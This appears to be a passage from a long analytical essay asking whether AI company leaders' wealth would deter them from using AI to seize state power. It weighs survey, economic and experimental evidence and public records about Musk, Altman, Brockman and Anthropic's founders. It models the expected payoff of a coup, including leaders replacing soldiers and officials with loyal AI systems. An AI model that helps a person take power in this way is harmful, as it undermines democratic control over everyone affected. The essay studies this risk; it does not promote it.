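Leaders decide based on how they expect to feel, and Kahneman pointed out that such expectations are often wrong. In their second survey, Donnelly and colleagues asked millionaires who rated their happiness below 10, the top score, how much more wealth would make them one point happier. The most common answer, given by 36.8%, was that no increase would change their happiness. Another 22.3% said twice their current wealth, and 18.4% said 50% more. Those who were below 9 and thought money could help were then asked what it would take to reach 10. About 27% said ten times their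 wealth, 25% said five times, and 23% said double.

The answers did not vary with wealth, so people with over $10 million were about as likely as those with $1 million to think they needed twice or ten times as much. The sums people thought they needed grew in proportion to what they had, and getting richer, at least within this range, did not bring them closer to having enough. The 36.8% may have been content, or they may have thought that no realistic sum would help, and the question did not distinguish between the two.

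Many of the others were probably too optimistic. They thought that doubling their wealth, or less, would add a full point, but the average scores of the survey's wealth bands differed by no more than about 0.3 points. One reason for such mistakes, according to Kahneman and Deaton, is that people get used to a higher income. The lasting difference in happiness between a richer and a poorer person is therefore much smaller than the delight or misery they would feel if they swapped places tomorrow. Someone imagining the results of seizing power would likewise be imagining how they would feel at first, before they got used to it.

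The wealth argument needs leaders to know how little they would gain, so happiness surveys alone cannot show that they would hold back.

### Happiness and what people choose

Even a leader who could predict their own happiness perfectly might not base their decision on it. Consumption may explain little of the link between money and happiness. In Killingsworth's phone study, people's sense of control over their lives accounted for 74% of the association between income and how they felt. He told CBS News that he suspected the link came from something "much more fundamental and psychologically deeper than simply buying more stuff". The wealthy Americans in the 1985 survey thought money made them happier when they used it to help other people and the world. They also valued the freedom it gave them to choose their leisure and friends.

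A founder with $100 billion already has most of that freedom, but the wish to change the world is harder to satisfy. On Gallup's ladder, people judge their lives against the best life they can imagine for themselves. Someone whose best possible life involves ending disease may feel far from the top however rich they are.

People also do many things that make their days worse. Kahneman and Deaton found that adults with children at home reported more stress, sadness and worry than those without, but few parents would take that as proof that having children was a mistake. A leader could likewise know that running a country would be miserable and still want to do it.

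## Why billionaires keep accumulating, and what giving pledges show

Many billionaires keep working to get richer, even though another million dollars may do almost nothing for them. Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI board member who has worked at three of Elon Musk's companies, testified in May 2026 that Musk works "maniac hours". These billionaires may be wrong about what more money will do for them, or they may want something other than what it buys. If they want something else, the falling value of personal spending is a poor guide to what they would risk.

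### Wealth as something to keep

The standard economic account holds that people save to spend later. Carroll (2000), in *Why Do the Rich Save So Much?*, compared this account with American household surveys from 1983 to 1995 and found that it doesn't explain the saving of the richest households. In his simulations, even savers who cared about the future as much as the present built up far less wealth relative to their incomes than the real top 1% had. People who save only to spend should also be drawing down their wealth by about age 80, but the richest 1% showed no sign of doing so.

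Saving for their children does not seem to have been their main reason. Only 2% of the richest households named an inheritance as their most important reason for saving, and only 4% put it among their top five. If it were the main reason, wealthy old people without children should have been spending freely. Essentially none of them reported spending more than their income, though the surveys included few such people. Tax records of people who died in 1982 also show that those without children had about as much wealth as those with them.

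Carroll concluded that the very rich either value wealth for its own sake or get something from unspent wealth, such as power or status. In his model, a person with lifetime resources w spends an amount c and keeps the rest, s = w − c. The person chooses c to maximise

c^(1−γ) / (1−γ) + (s + k)^(1−α) / (1−α)

The first term is the value of spending, with the same curvature γ as before. The second is the value of wealth the person keeps, with its own curvature α. The positive constant k makes the first dollars more useful to spend than to keep, so people with little money spend all of it. The important assumption is that α is smaller than γ, so the value of keeping another dollar falls more slowly than the value of spending one. (Carroll uses different letters.)

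Anyone rich enough to keep something will spend until the last dollar is worth the same either way:

c^(−γ) = (s + k)^(−α)

Carroll solved this for γ = 2, α = 1 and k = 1, which gives c² = s + 1. He gave no units, but we can count in millions of dollars.

| Lifetime resources | Amount spent | Amount kept | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $1 million | nothing | 0% |
| $5 million | $2 million | $3 million | 60% |
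| $109 million | $10 million | $99 million | 91% |
| $10.1 billion | $100 million | $10 billion | 99% |

Everyone in the table has the same preferences. The billionaire keeps nearly everything because further spending adds so little value that even a mild liking for owning wealth outweighs it. Carroll stresses that the model requires only "a modest amount of greed". Many luxuries of the rich, such as art, estates and sports teams, are assets, so buying them hardly reduces a fortune. Carroll calculated that when Bill Gates was worth $40 billion, he would have had to spend over $10 million a day on things with no resale value to stop getting richer.

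In the main example, with γ at 2, the leader with $100 billion needed a 99.999% chance of success. Under this model, if the leader also values wealth directly, as in the table, the required chance drops to about 64%. If α were 0, it would be about 0.1%. So for someone this rich, the answer depends mostly on α, which the surveys and insurance studies behind the estimates of γ did not measure. Carroll did not measure it either, and picked α = 1 because it made the equation easy to solve.

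Macroeconomists have increasingly put wealth directly into the utility functions in their models, according to *Wealth in the Utility Function and Consumption Inequality* (Luo, Nie and Zou, 2021). That suggests the idea is useful, but Carroll quotes the economist Joan Robinson's old objection that utility theory is circular, since one can always explain behaviour by inventing a taste for it. So he looked for independent support in what rich people had said about themselves. The oil magnate H. L. Hunt called money "just a way of keeping score". James Stillman, a nineteenth-century financier, said that he and his peers were playing for power. Cornelius Vanderbilt warned that anyone who gives away surplus money gives away control.

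Carroll chose these quotations to illustrate his point, so they don't show how common each motive is. He also acknowledges that his model cannot tell the motives apart. Someone who saves to endow a hospital, someone who enjoys winning at business and someone who wants power may all save the same amount. Carroll wanted to predict saving and the effects of taxes, so he didn't need to distinguish them. But these three people could respond very differently to a chance to take over a government.

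### What became of the Giving Pledge

Giving should be better evidence of billionaires' motives than saving is, because a person who wants wealth for its own sake has little reason to part with it. The best-known public commitment is the Giving Pledge, which Bill Gates, Melinda French Gates and Warren Buffett launched in 2010. Signers promise to give at least half their wealth to charity, during their lives or at death. The promise is voluntary, and the organisers do not track who has given what.

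Collins, DeVaan and colleagues (2025) compiled the pledge's record in *The Giving Pledge at 15*, a report for the Institute for Policy Studies, a progressive think tank. By July 2025, 256 individuals, couples and families had signed, 194 of them American. The report focuses on the 57 American signers from 2010, of whom 32 were still billionaires. Those 32 had a combined $908 billion, up 283% since 2010 (166% after inflation), which implies they started with about $237 billion. Only three of them had become poorer.

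The 57 original signers had given away about $206 billion. About $164 billion of this, or 80%, went to private foundations, mostly controlled by the donors or their families. At least another $5 billion went to donor-advised funds, charitable accounts whose donors can recommend grants later. At most about $37 billion went directly to working charities, although foundations pass money on too. The foundations set up by the living original signers held $120 billion in 2023, and the median foundation paid out 9.2% that year.

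Collins and colleagues judged whether signers had kept their promise by dividing each signer's gifts by the sum of those gifts and the signer's remaining wealth. By this measure, the 32 billionaires had given 17.8%, and only one couple, Laura and John Arnold, had passed 50%. Of the 22 American signers who had died, eight had given at least half, though some estates were still unsettled. These figures are estimates because donors can give through private companies and donor-advised funds without disclosing it.

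### Reluctant donors or rising share prices

It is tempting to read 17.8% as evidence that billionaires can't bear to part with their money. But share prices account for much of the shortfall. The percentage implies gifts of about $197 billion, which is 83% of what the same people owned in 2010. If their assets had not grown, gifts of that size would easily have met the pledge. Instead, their remaining wealth rose by about $671 billion, more than three times everything they had given. (Some of the gifts came before 2010, and Buffett and the Gateses made more than half of them.)

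The measure also understates early giving, because it counts gifts at their original value and remaining wealth at its current value. Suppose someone with $10 billion gave away half in 2010, and the other $5 billion then grew by 283%. They would now have about $19 billion and score 21%, even though they kept their promise immediately.

Collins attributes the growth to how the economy is organised rather than to meanness, and told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that it was "not the fault of the billionaires" (*Is the Giving Pledge Living Up to Its Potential?*, 2025). Lake points out in *George Soros never signed the Giving Pledge* (2026) that MacKenzie Scott, who received Amazon shares in her divorce from Jeff Bezos, has given away $26 billion and is still getting richer.

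However, rising share prices don't explain why so many owners wait to give, because they could donate the shares now and the charity would get the growth. *Has the Giving Pledge Changed Giving?*, an older article in The Chronicle of Philanthropy, cites an estimate that about 2,000 American families with at least $500 million each gave away only 1.2% of their assets in 2017. The American Bazaar reports that new signings of the pledge have also declined, from 113 families in the first five years to 72 in the next five and 43 in the five after that.

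Some signers have changed their minds. The pledge letter of Brian Armstrong, who runs the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, disappeared from the Giving Pledge website in 2024 without a public explanation, according to *Warren Buffett Defends the Giving Pledge as ‘Billionaire Backlash’ Grows* (Shibu, 2026). Larry Ellison of Oracle said in 2025 that he was "amending" his commitment to fund his own research institute and for-profit ventures. The investor Peter Thiel says he has encouraged signers to withdraw and that most of those he has spoken to expressed regret. He and his allies argue that building successful businesses is the better way to give back.

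Leaving the pledge, or never joining it, is therefore poor evidence that someone is unwilling to give. The investor George Soros never signed, but according to a *Forbes* estimate that Lake cites, he has given away 76% of his fortune, compared with 30% for Buffett.

The pledge's defenders say critics judge it too harshly. A spokesperson called the Institute for Policy Studies report "misleading" for excluding gifts to foundations, but the percentages above include such gifts. A better defence is that signers have until they die to give, so the living ones have not broken any promise. Taryn Jensen, the pledge's interim lead, says many signers have already met their commitments (Angelo, 2026, *Peter Thiel is actively convincing billionaires to abandon The Giving Pledge*). Buffett considers the pledge "quite a success", though he told shareholders in 2025 that his own early plans for grand philanthropy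 had not proved feasible.

Gifts on this scale support premise 2 of the wealth argument, since people who give away billions presumably don't need them for personal spending. The gifts support premise 4 much less. A donor who moves money into a family foundation can no longer spend it on luxuries but still has a large say in which causes, institutions and researchers get it, so someone who wanted influence and didn't care about luxury might make the same gift.

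### The fortunes and promises of AI company leaders

Altman, Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, whose company Meta also builds advanced AI, have all signed the pledge, according to The American Bazaar. Zuckerberg signed with his wife, Priscilla Chan, in 2010, and Collins and colleagues estimate that the couple's wealth has since grown by more than 4,000%. Musk was the world's richest man in March 2026, according to Angelo. Thiel has said he urged Musk to withdraw his pledge.

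Whether Altman holds shares in OpenAI is weak evidence of what he wants. A chief executive can have reasons for accepting equity besides wanting to spend the proceeds. Refusing it would show little interest in money, but an executive who does so keeps the authority of the job and may still want power.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, filed publicly for a stock-market flotation in October 2026, so there are more precise figures for its founders' wealth. Each of the seven holds about 240 million shares. *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (Lichtenberg, 2026) values each stake at about $14 billion, using the share price from the company's latest private funding round. The Free Press Journal's *Here's How Much Anthropic's Seven Co-Founders Could Each Be Worth* estimates $27 billion to $29 billion each if the flotation values the company at $2 trillion, a valuation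 that does not come from the prospectus.

All seven founders have pledged to give 80% of their holdings to philanthropic causes, though the pledges are not legally binding. At the private-round price, a founder who kept the pledge would have about $2.8 billion left. That is far more than most people could spend, so keeping the pledge would have little effect on a founder's personal comfort, but it would do much more to limit what they could spend on projects.

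Keeping the promise would also slightly weaken the wealth argument. Someone with $14 billion, logarithmic utility and the same possible outcomes as before ($100 trillion or $1 million) needs about a 52% chance of success to gamble. Someone with $2.8 billion needs about 43%, because they have less to lose. The calculation leaves out what generosity may reveal about a person's character and any concern for the causes that would get the money, so it would be strange to conclude from it that generous founders are more dangerous.

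Anthropic's founders can also give away most of their money without giving up a similar share of control. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, each plans to sell about 3.4 million shares in the IPO, or 1.4% of their holding, and an entity called Founder LLC will own a single share with 50.1% of the total votes. Mint's *Anthropic's Wall Street debut* says the founders control that entity. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, can also vote 4.6 million shares owned by donor-advised funds. A separate trust can appoint a majority of the board, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule it. He expects the founders to largely run the company indefinitely.

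None of this implies that the founders want to seize power, as the arrangement is lawful and public. But Vanderbilt's warning that giving away money means giving away control does not apply to a company set up this way. If the founders keep their pledge to give away 80% of the equity, that is good evidence about how much they want money for themselves, but almost no evidence about how much they want to be in charge.

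### Brockman's journal

AI company leaders rarely leave a private record of what they wanted before getting rich, but one became public in the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. In 2017, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's co-founder and president, had written in his journal, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" *Musk v. Altman live updates* (Wang, 2026) reports that he testified his stake in the company was now worth nearly $30 billion. Musk's lawyer asked why he had not donated the other $29 billion to OpenAI's nonprofit, and OpenAI's lawyer objected to the questions as irrelevant grandstanding.

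Brockman said the mission had always been his main motivation, ahead of money. He described the journal entries as deeply personal writing that expressed frustration rather than a plan. He also argued that OpenAI's present structure had produced "the most well-resourced nonprofit in history".

His account fits the facts. Someone who works mainly for a mission may still wonder, on a bad day, how to become a billionaire, and a founder's shares can rise in value without the founder trying to get richer. But the facts would look much the same if his goal had been $1 billion and that had stopped feeling like enough once he passed it. One line from a journal isn't enough to tell which is true. It shows that he gave some thought to becoming very rich, which he has not denied, but not that he wants ever more money, let alone political power.

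### Who remains in charge

People often decide how much money would be enough, then keep accumulating more after they reach that amount. Carroll cites a historian's account of Andrew Carnegie and the mining magnate William Boyce Thompson, who each promised themselves they would retire at a certain level of wealth but didn't. Carnegie later gave away more than 90% of his fortune, so people who keep accumulating money don't necessarily want to keep it.

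Billionaires who stop accumulating are harder to find because they drop out of the groups that researchers and journalists study. The 283% growth figure for Giving Pledge signers, for example, covers only those who are still billionaires. It leaves out seven original signers who no longer are, largely because they gave so much away. The seven include some of the most generous signers, although many of them were barely billionaires to begin with.

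The same thing probably happens at the top of companies. A founder who decides $50 million is enough can sell the business or let somebody else run it. Many of the millionaires in the happiness surveys thought more wealth would not make them happier. Someone who feels that way has one less reason to spend another decade building a company. The people still in charge after that decade are more likely to want something they don't yet have, so what is true of rich people on average may not be true of them.

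Suppose 5% of founders have an insatiable motive, meaning that no amount of what they want would ever be enough. If leaders are just like other founders, the chance that at least one of six independent leaders has such a motive is about 26%. But if four-fifths of the satiable founders left before reaching the top and all the insatiable ones stayed, the insatiable share would rise from 5% to about 21%, and the chance of at least one among six leaders would rise to about 75%.

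These percentages are invented, and the real effect could be much smaller. Founders also stay because they enjoy the work or believe in the mission, and investors and boards may push out someone whose ambition frightens them. An insatiable wish for a bigger company is also very different from a willingness to break the law. The six leaders' motives may be correlated, since they have worked in the same industry and sometimes in the same company. If so, the chance that at least one is insatiable is lower than these figures suggest, but the chance that several are is higher.

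## Wanting control for its own sake

Founders who stay in charge long after they have made more than they can spend may do so because they like being the one who decides. That would be a problem for premise 4, because running a country offers many more decisions than running a company. But chief executives who keep control also keep the salary, the standing and the chance to steer the company toward some goal, so staying in the job does not prove that they enjoy deciding for its own sake. Economists have tried to isolate this motive with games in which the right to decide brings nothing else.

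### Paying to decide

In some of these games, a principal can either make a choice that affects two people's pay or leave it to an agent. In one early version, principals often kept the choice even when delegating would have earned both people more. Fear of regret may explain part of this. But Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, found that principals also valued the right to decide, apart from what it earned them. They valued it more when more money was at stake. They also valued it more when the agent's interests were close to their own, which is when delegating should be safest.

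That experiment did not show what the principals liked about deciding. Keeping the choice gave them a say over the agent's pay, but it also stopped the agent from having a say over theirs.

Pikulina and Tergiman (2017), in *Preferences for Power*, designed a game in which the other person had no say. Each of 288 students could accept $12.30 for themselves and $12.30 for an anonymous partner, or pay a price, which varied by round up to $2, to set the partner's pay anywhere from nothing to $16.30. In the second part, the students faced the same results as fixed options. For example, someone who had paid $1 and given the partner $16.30 now chose between that outcome and the equal split. Students who had paid because they cared what the partner got should give up the dollar again, while those who had paid for the pleasure of choosing should keep it, because the dollar no longer let them set the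 partner's pay.

Of the students whose choices were consistent enough to classify, about 28% paid in the first part but not in the second. On average, this group would pay up to $1.08, or about 9% of what they could have earned. Another 4.5% both enjoyed the power and cared about the partner's pay, and nearly half paid for neither.

The students who paid only for power gave their partners $9.91 on average, and the amounts varied a good deal from round to round, while students who cared about their partners almost always gave the maximum. Those who paid only for power seem to have cared more about choosing than about any particular result. Hardly anyone paid for power alone when Pikulina and Tergiman replaced the partner with a charity, or when paying only made a computer pick the partner's amount at random. So the attraction was in directly determining what happened to another person.

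*Who wants Power?* (Gomez-Martinez and Herz, 2025) reports the largest test so far, with 1,800 people in six countries. Participants first made ten choices about how to divide points between two strangers, which the researchers used to find two divisions that each participant liked equally. Participants could then pay to choose between those two divisions for a new pair of strangers, or let somebody else choose. Since they liked both divisions equally and their own earnings did not depend on which was chosen, any payment had to be for the choosing itself.

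Of the 1,514 people for whom the method worked, 41.4% would pay to choose, 39.8% would pay nothing, and 18.8% would pay to avoid choosing. Those willing to pay to choose gave up 8.2% of their money on average. They also tended to put less weight on equality and to view rule by strong leaders or the army more favorably. This is a correlation with questionnaire answers, and a person can hold such opinions without being tempted to join a coup.

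Other evidence suggests that most people want control more because they dislike interference than because they enjoy power over others. In Neri and Rommeswinkel's *Decision Rights* (2014), people bid in an auction for the right to make a choice affecting themselves and a partner. The experiment varied how much the right gave bidders freedom over their own outcome, power over their partner's, or protection from their partner's decisions. On average, participants valued the right itself at about 20% of the difference between the best and worst payoffs. A dislike of interference best explained the behaviour of 56% to 77% of participants, depending on the analysis, and there was only weak evidence that they enjoyed power.

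These results are compatible. The students in the first game faced no interference, so power was the only thing they could buy. When people could also buy protection, most seem to have bid for protection. A sizeable minority may enjoy having power over others, while a larger number dislike being under someone else's control.

### How much the taste is worth

In the earlier calculation, a leader with $100 billion and logarithmic utility needed a 62.5% chance of success. If the leader would also give up 8.2% of their fortune for the pleasure of ruling, an amount taken from these experiments, the required chance falls to 62.2%.

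Someone might want to rule a country far more than to divide points between two strangers. In the earlier example where control lowered the threshold to 38%, the leader valued control as much as the difference between having $1 million and having $100 billion, and so would give up all but $1 million of the fortune to get it. No experiment has come close to testing for a desire that strong.

The participants were also students and members of the public. People who would pay to avoid deciding for others probably do not often become chief executives, so the average leader presumably likes control more than the average participant did, though it is unknown how much more.

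### Power over others and freedom from them

Psychologists make a distinction similar to the one in the auction experiment. *A two-factor scale of perceived power* defines social power as control over other people's outcomes and personal power as control over one's own. A prime minister with a full diary and a restless party may have a great deal of social power but not much personal power.

A team of social psychologists ran nine studies in Europe, the United States and India to find out whether people who want power are seeking influence over others or autonomy, meaning freedom from other people's influence. People who saw power as a source of autonomy tended to want it more, while seeing it as influence over others did not predict wanting it. Gaining autonomy reduced people's desire for power, but gaining influence did not.

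If AI company leaders are similar, this supports the wealth argument. Money can buy most of the freedom a private person could want, and a founder with $100 billion never needs to take a job, follow orders or attend a meeting again. People also seem to stop wanting more autonomy once they have enough.

However, a founder may see the company as part of their own life and take interference with it personally. Wealth doesn't stop a board from dismissing them, a regulator from delaying a product or a government from taking over the company. In 2023, OpenAI's board removed Altman as chief executive. Former board members have cited his "resistance to board oversight" among their reasons, as well as doubts about his honesty, which he rejects. He returned five days later, after employees protested.

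Seizing power would get rid of the regulator and the board, but it might not make the leader freer, since rulers have to worry about their guards, allies and rivals. Leach, Weick and Lammers, in *Does influence beget autonomy?*, combined data from about 800 people, none of whom ruled a country, and found that more influence over others was not associated with more personal freedom. If a leader's AI workforce really was loyal, the leader would need fewer human allies than past dictators did and might be freer than they were.

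Failure would be disastrous for a leader who wants freedom, because prison would take nearly all of it away. Suppose the leader with the 62.5% threshold values their present freedom as much as five tenfold increases in wealth and would lose all of it by failing. If success would add freedom worth only one more tenfold increase, the threshold rises to 71%. Now suppose a different leader, with the same wealth at stake, wants power over others and has influence worth one tenfold increase to lose and five to gain. That leader's threshold is 43%. We made up these values to illustrate that a desire for control can make a seizure more or less attractive, depending on whether the leader wants freedom or power over others.

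As with money, a leader who expects to lose their freedom anyway has less reason to hold back.

### What founders give up to stay in charge

Founders of ordinary companies face a similar choice between money and control. A young company usually needs outside investment and experienced managers, and the founder tends to lose some control by bringing in either. *The founder's dilemma* (Wasserman, 2008) describes this as a choice between being rich and being king. Founders who give up more equity to attract investors and staff tend to build more valuable companies, often with someone else as chief executive.

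In *The Throne vs. the Kingdom*, Wasserman (2016) tested the idea on 6,130 American startups and found that those whose founder still controlled the board or held the chief executive's job were significantly less valuable. According to *Founder's Dilemmas*, a talk on this research, founders who had kept both kinds of control owned stakes worth 52% as much as those of founders who had given up both.

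This suggests, but doesn't prove, that many founders give up a lot of money to keep control. Investors compete to fund promising companies and avoid weak ones, so some founders may still be in charge because nobody offered to invest. Others may have kept control because they wrongly expected it to make them rich. There are also prominent exceptions. Axios' *The founder control premium* (2021) points out that investors no longer seemed to discount large companies with a dominant founder, and gives Tesla as an example of one that traded at a premium.

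Even if we take the 52% at face value, it implies a fairly modest taste for control. With logarithmic utility, a leader who would accept about half the wealth in exchange for control would have a threshold of about 60% instead of 62.5%. This estimate of the taste for control is a minimum, because a founder might have been willing to give up more. But large sums are a poor measure of how much very rich people want something. By premise 2, a billionaire who gives up $10 billion to keep control of a company gives up something worth very little to them.

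### The 2017 negotiations over OpenAI

The fullest public record of AI company leaders arguing about control comes from the trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI in April and May 2026. Musk, Altman, Brockman and others founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015. By 2017 they thought they needed more money than donations could bring in. They discussed setting up a for-profit subsidiary but could not agree on who would own and run it.

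Altman testified that Musk first suggested taking 90% of the equity himself, according to *OpenAI boss Sam Altman says Musk wanted control of company* (Hairsine, 2026). Altman said the figure came down later, but "it always was a majority." Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* reports that Altman also described an early push by Musk for a merger with Tesla.

Altman said the other founders asked Musk what would happen to his control when he died. Altman recalled Musk answering that he had not thought about it much, but "maybe I should pass it to my children." Altman called this a "hair-raising moment". Some coverage reported that Musk wanted his children to inherit control, which is more definite than the words Altman recalled. Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026) adds that, by Altman's account, Musk said he wanted control only in the early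 days but would not sign a contract saying so.

Musk agreed that he had sought a majority stake at first. He testified that it would have shrunk as OpenAI grew and took on more shareholders, as had happened at Tesla, where he said he started with a majority and now has about 15%. OpenAI replied that nothing guaranteed he would ever give up his majority on the board (Ortutay, 2026, *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings in trial*).

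News reports differ on how large that board would have been. Ortutay reports that Musk sought four of seven seats. Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026) says he could have filled four seats on a board of 12, with one each for Altman, Brockman and another co-founder, Ilya Sutskever. Both could be right if the board was to start with seven members and grow. The difference matters because four seats would have given Musk a majority on a board of seven but only a third of the votes on a board of 12.

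The board seats are better evidence of a desire for control than the equity is, because a majority of seats would have added votes without adding wealth. A 90% stake would have brought both, and Musk argued that his share should reflect that he was OpenAI's biggest backer. But a founder can want control of the board for many reasons, including a belief that the company will otherwise fail or do harm. Musk testified that he had helped start OpenAI because he worried about the safety of AI and did not want companies like Google to be the only ones controlling it.

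The others also had more than one possible motive. In an email, Sutskever warned of an "AGI dictatorship". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is the better-than-human AI that OpenAI wanted to build. His warning was about what one person's control might lead to, and it is not evidence that Musk planned to become a dictator. Altman testified that the founders had started OpenAI partly because they did not think any one person should control AGI, "no matter how good their intents are". But he also said that Musk's proposals undervalued the other founders' work and that he wanted to stand up for Brockman and Sutskever. Musk said his co-founders went back on their agreement because they wanted as many of the shares as possible for themselves. Brockman wrote the journal line about reaching $1 billion in the same year.

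We should be careful with all this testimony because Musk and Altman were describing conversations from nine years earlier, and when they testified they were business competitors on opposite sides of a lawsuit. Both had tried to become OpenAI's chief executive in its early years, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Musk's lawyer challenged Altman's honesty, citing several former colleagues who had called him untrustworthy. Altman answered that he believed he was "an honest and trustworthy businessperson".

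After two hours of deliberation, an advisory jury found that Musk had sued too late. The judge adopted that finding on May 18, 2026 and dismissed his claims, so neither the jury nor the judge decided whether Musk had wanted lasting control or whether Altman and Brockman had been after money.

Both sides agree that Musk sought initial control, his co-founders resisted, and the deal fell through. They were bargaining over a company that any of them could lawfully have run, and people who argue over board seats need not want to rule a country. But Musk's fortune would have been a poor guide to how the negotiation went, because he was already very rich and control still mattered enough for the talks to fail over it.

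### Altman's ring of power

Altman returned to the subject in an April 2026 blog post, published after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at his home. The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home* (2026) reports that he compared the conflicts within the AI industry to the "ring of power" from Tolkien's novels, which its bearers find very hard to give up. By his account, people who have seen what AGI could be can't stop trying to control it.

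The only solution he could think of was to share the technology widely and "for no one to have the ring". He said this meant giving individuals more power and keeping the democratic system in control. He also said that OpenAI should have a voice but not "all the power", and that he was proud of resisting Musk's push for control.

Any chief executive could easily have written this post, whatever they wanted. Opposing a rival's control in 2017 is also weak evidence of motive, since someone who wanted control for themselves would have done the same as someone who thought nobody should have it. The post is more useful as a public commitment, because employees and officials could cite it against Altman if OpenAI later sought to escape democratic control.

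His proposal also makes sense for someone who mostly dislikes being under other people's control, because leaders who can't be sure of winning have good reason to support limits on everyone, as Forethought's report argued. But each leader has to trust the others to keep to those limits, and a leader who loses that trust has a reason to race for power.

### Whether running a company is enough

Money can partly satisfy this motive. It buys freedom in private life, and enough voting shares bring control of a company. But it does not bring power over people who refuse to be bought, since employees can resign, and customers and voters can say no.

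The best defense of the wealth argument is that a company already gives its leader plenty of control. The students in the Power Game gave up a dollar to set one stranger's pay, while a chief executive can set the pay of thousands, decide who gets promoted, and choose what an AI system will and won't do for its users. If leaders want to make decisions that affect people, they can do so lawfully every day, with no risk of prison.

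In some people, though, the desire may grow with the opportunities. In the nine studies of why people want power, having more influence did not reduce the desire for it. In 2025 Musk, who already ran Tesla and several other companies, asked for more voting influence at Tesla, though not a majority. This was a legitimate request. He may have wanted more say or protection from removal, but either way, running the company without more votes was not enough for him.

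Lawful control is also not fully secure, because even founders with most of the votes sometimes have to step down over poor results, legal trouble or pressure from employees and the public. Lawful leadership mostly offers influence, whereas the ruler of a state can make people obey. In the Power Game, students would pay to determine a partner's earnings but not to influence them at random. Seizing power could therefore give the minority who enjoy power over others something that running a company does not.

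A person who loves making decisions might have another reason not to seize power with AI. The plan works by replacing soldiers and officials with AI systems, which would then make nearly all the decisions that the old government made. The principals in the experiments often refused to delegate a single choice, even to an agent who wanted much the same things. Someone who seized power with AI would have to delegate far more, to an agent whose loyalty is hard to check.

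## Standing relative to rivals

A leader who does not especially enjoy making decisions may still want to be ahead of the other people who run AI companies. More money may not help much, because those rivals are usually rich too and may be getting richer just as fast.

### Why growth cannot supply first place

The value of a positional good depends on having more of it, or ranking higher in it, than other people. The economist Fred Hirsch developed the idea in 1976, and Robert Frank applied it to pay and status at work in 1985. A warm house keeps its owner warm whatever the neighbours have, but the largest house in town stops being the largest when someone builds a bigger one. Economic growth can therefore give everybody a warm house without letting more people own the largest one.

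A simple formula for rank shows how this differs from ordinary wealth. Give each of n people the score

R = (i − 1) / (n − 1)

where i is the person's place counted from the bottom. Five leaders with $10 billion, $20 billion, $50 billion, $100 billion and $400 billion then score 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. If all five double their money, no score changes, so someone who cares only about rank is no better off. The scores always add up to 2.5, so one leader can rise only if another falls.

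The leader with $400 billion already ranks first, and another $100 trillion would not raise that rank. A person can therefore fully satisfy a wish for rank, but only one person can do so at a time.

A leader can also rise in rank by making other people poorer. Suppose the leader with $100 billion lost a third of it in a coup that ruined the rival with $400 billion. By the measure used in the wealth argument, this would be a loss, but the leader would move from second place to first.

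### Evidence that people care about rank

The formula comes from Boyce, Brown and Moore (2010), who tested it in *Money and Happiness: Rank of Income, not Income, Affects Life Satisfaction*. They analysed 86,679 answers from a British household survey, collected between 1997 and 2004, in which adults rated their satisfaction with life from 1 to 7. Income and income rank each predicted satisfaction when tested separately, but only rank did when the two were tested together. The researchers got similar results when they ranked people only against others in the same region, of a similar age, or of the same sex and level of education.

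Income rank explained satisfaction only slightly better than income itself did, though. With controls such as age and marital status included, rank explained 8.38% of the variation and income explained 8.26%. The two are hard to separate because people who earn more also rank higher. The researchers acknowledge that income rank may also stand in for social rank more generally.

If they are right, we may have to read premise 2 differently. Most incomes are bunched towards the lower end, so a small raise takes a low earner past many others and a high earner past hardly anyone. Extra money would then matter less to the rich partly because they have fewer people left to overtake. Estimates of γ would partly reflect how incomes are distributed, so they would be a poor guide to how much extra money matters to someone who only wants to overtake one particular person.

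Boyce and colleagues also found that the score best fitted people's satisfaction when each person above them counted 1.75 times as much as each person below. The table gives five leaders' scores with and without this weighting. If a leader cares only about rank, and would be first after a successful seizure and last after a failed one, the score is also the probability of success at which an attempt would break even.

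| Present place | Break-even probability | Break-even probability if people above count 1.75 times as much |
|---|---|---|
| First | 100% | 100% |
| Second | 75% | 63% |
| Third | 50% | 36% |
| Fourth | 25% | 16% |
| Fifth | 0% | 0% |

If leaders cared only about their rank among rivals, the one in first place would gain nothing by seizing power, while the one in last place could try without risking a lower rank. Nobody cares only about rank, so the real difference would be smaller, but the wish to be first should still tempt the leaders who are behind more than the one in front.

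Other researchers have asked people to choose between being better off and being ahead of others. In *Is more always better?*, Solnick and Hemenway (1998) found that people preferred to be more attractive than others even if that meant being less attractive in absolute terms. Relative position also mattered a good deal for intelligence and praise from a supervisor, and least for holiday time. In a later survey, they found that people cared more about relative position in income and house size than in health and safety. These findings may give a leader who is considering seizing power a reason for caution. The gain would partly be in status relative to rivals, but a leader who ended up dead or in prison would lose things that matter regardless of what rivals have.

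In one of two studies in *Striving for superiority*, Anderson and Hildreth (2016) gave 226 students invented ratings of their own status and that of the rest of their group, either 4 or 6 on a 7-point scale. Status meant the respect, admiration and voluntary deference that others give a person. Students felt best when they had a 6 and the others had a 4, though the difference between this and everyone having a 6 fell just short of conventional statistical significance. When everyone had the same rating, students felt no better with a 6 than with a 4.

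In the other study, 715 Americans chose between two groups. In one version, they could have a status of 5 in a group averaging 6, or 4.5 in a group averaging 4, and 64% chose the lower status that put them above their group's average. Across all versions, the researchers estimated the weight on relative status at 0.52, where 0 means caring only about one's own level and 1 means caring only about the comparison. Participants may have understated how competitive they were, to avoid looking bad.

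### How far this reaches billionaires

None of these studies is much evidence about billionaires. The average household income in the American sample was between $35,000 and $50,000, and the British survey was designed to represent ordinary households. Anderson and Hildreth found that competitiveness about status was not consistently linked to sex, age, income or narcissism. That finding gives no particular reason to think people stop wanting to be ahead as they get richer, but it also doesn't support the common suspicion that founders must want this unusually strongly.

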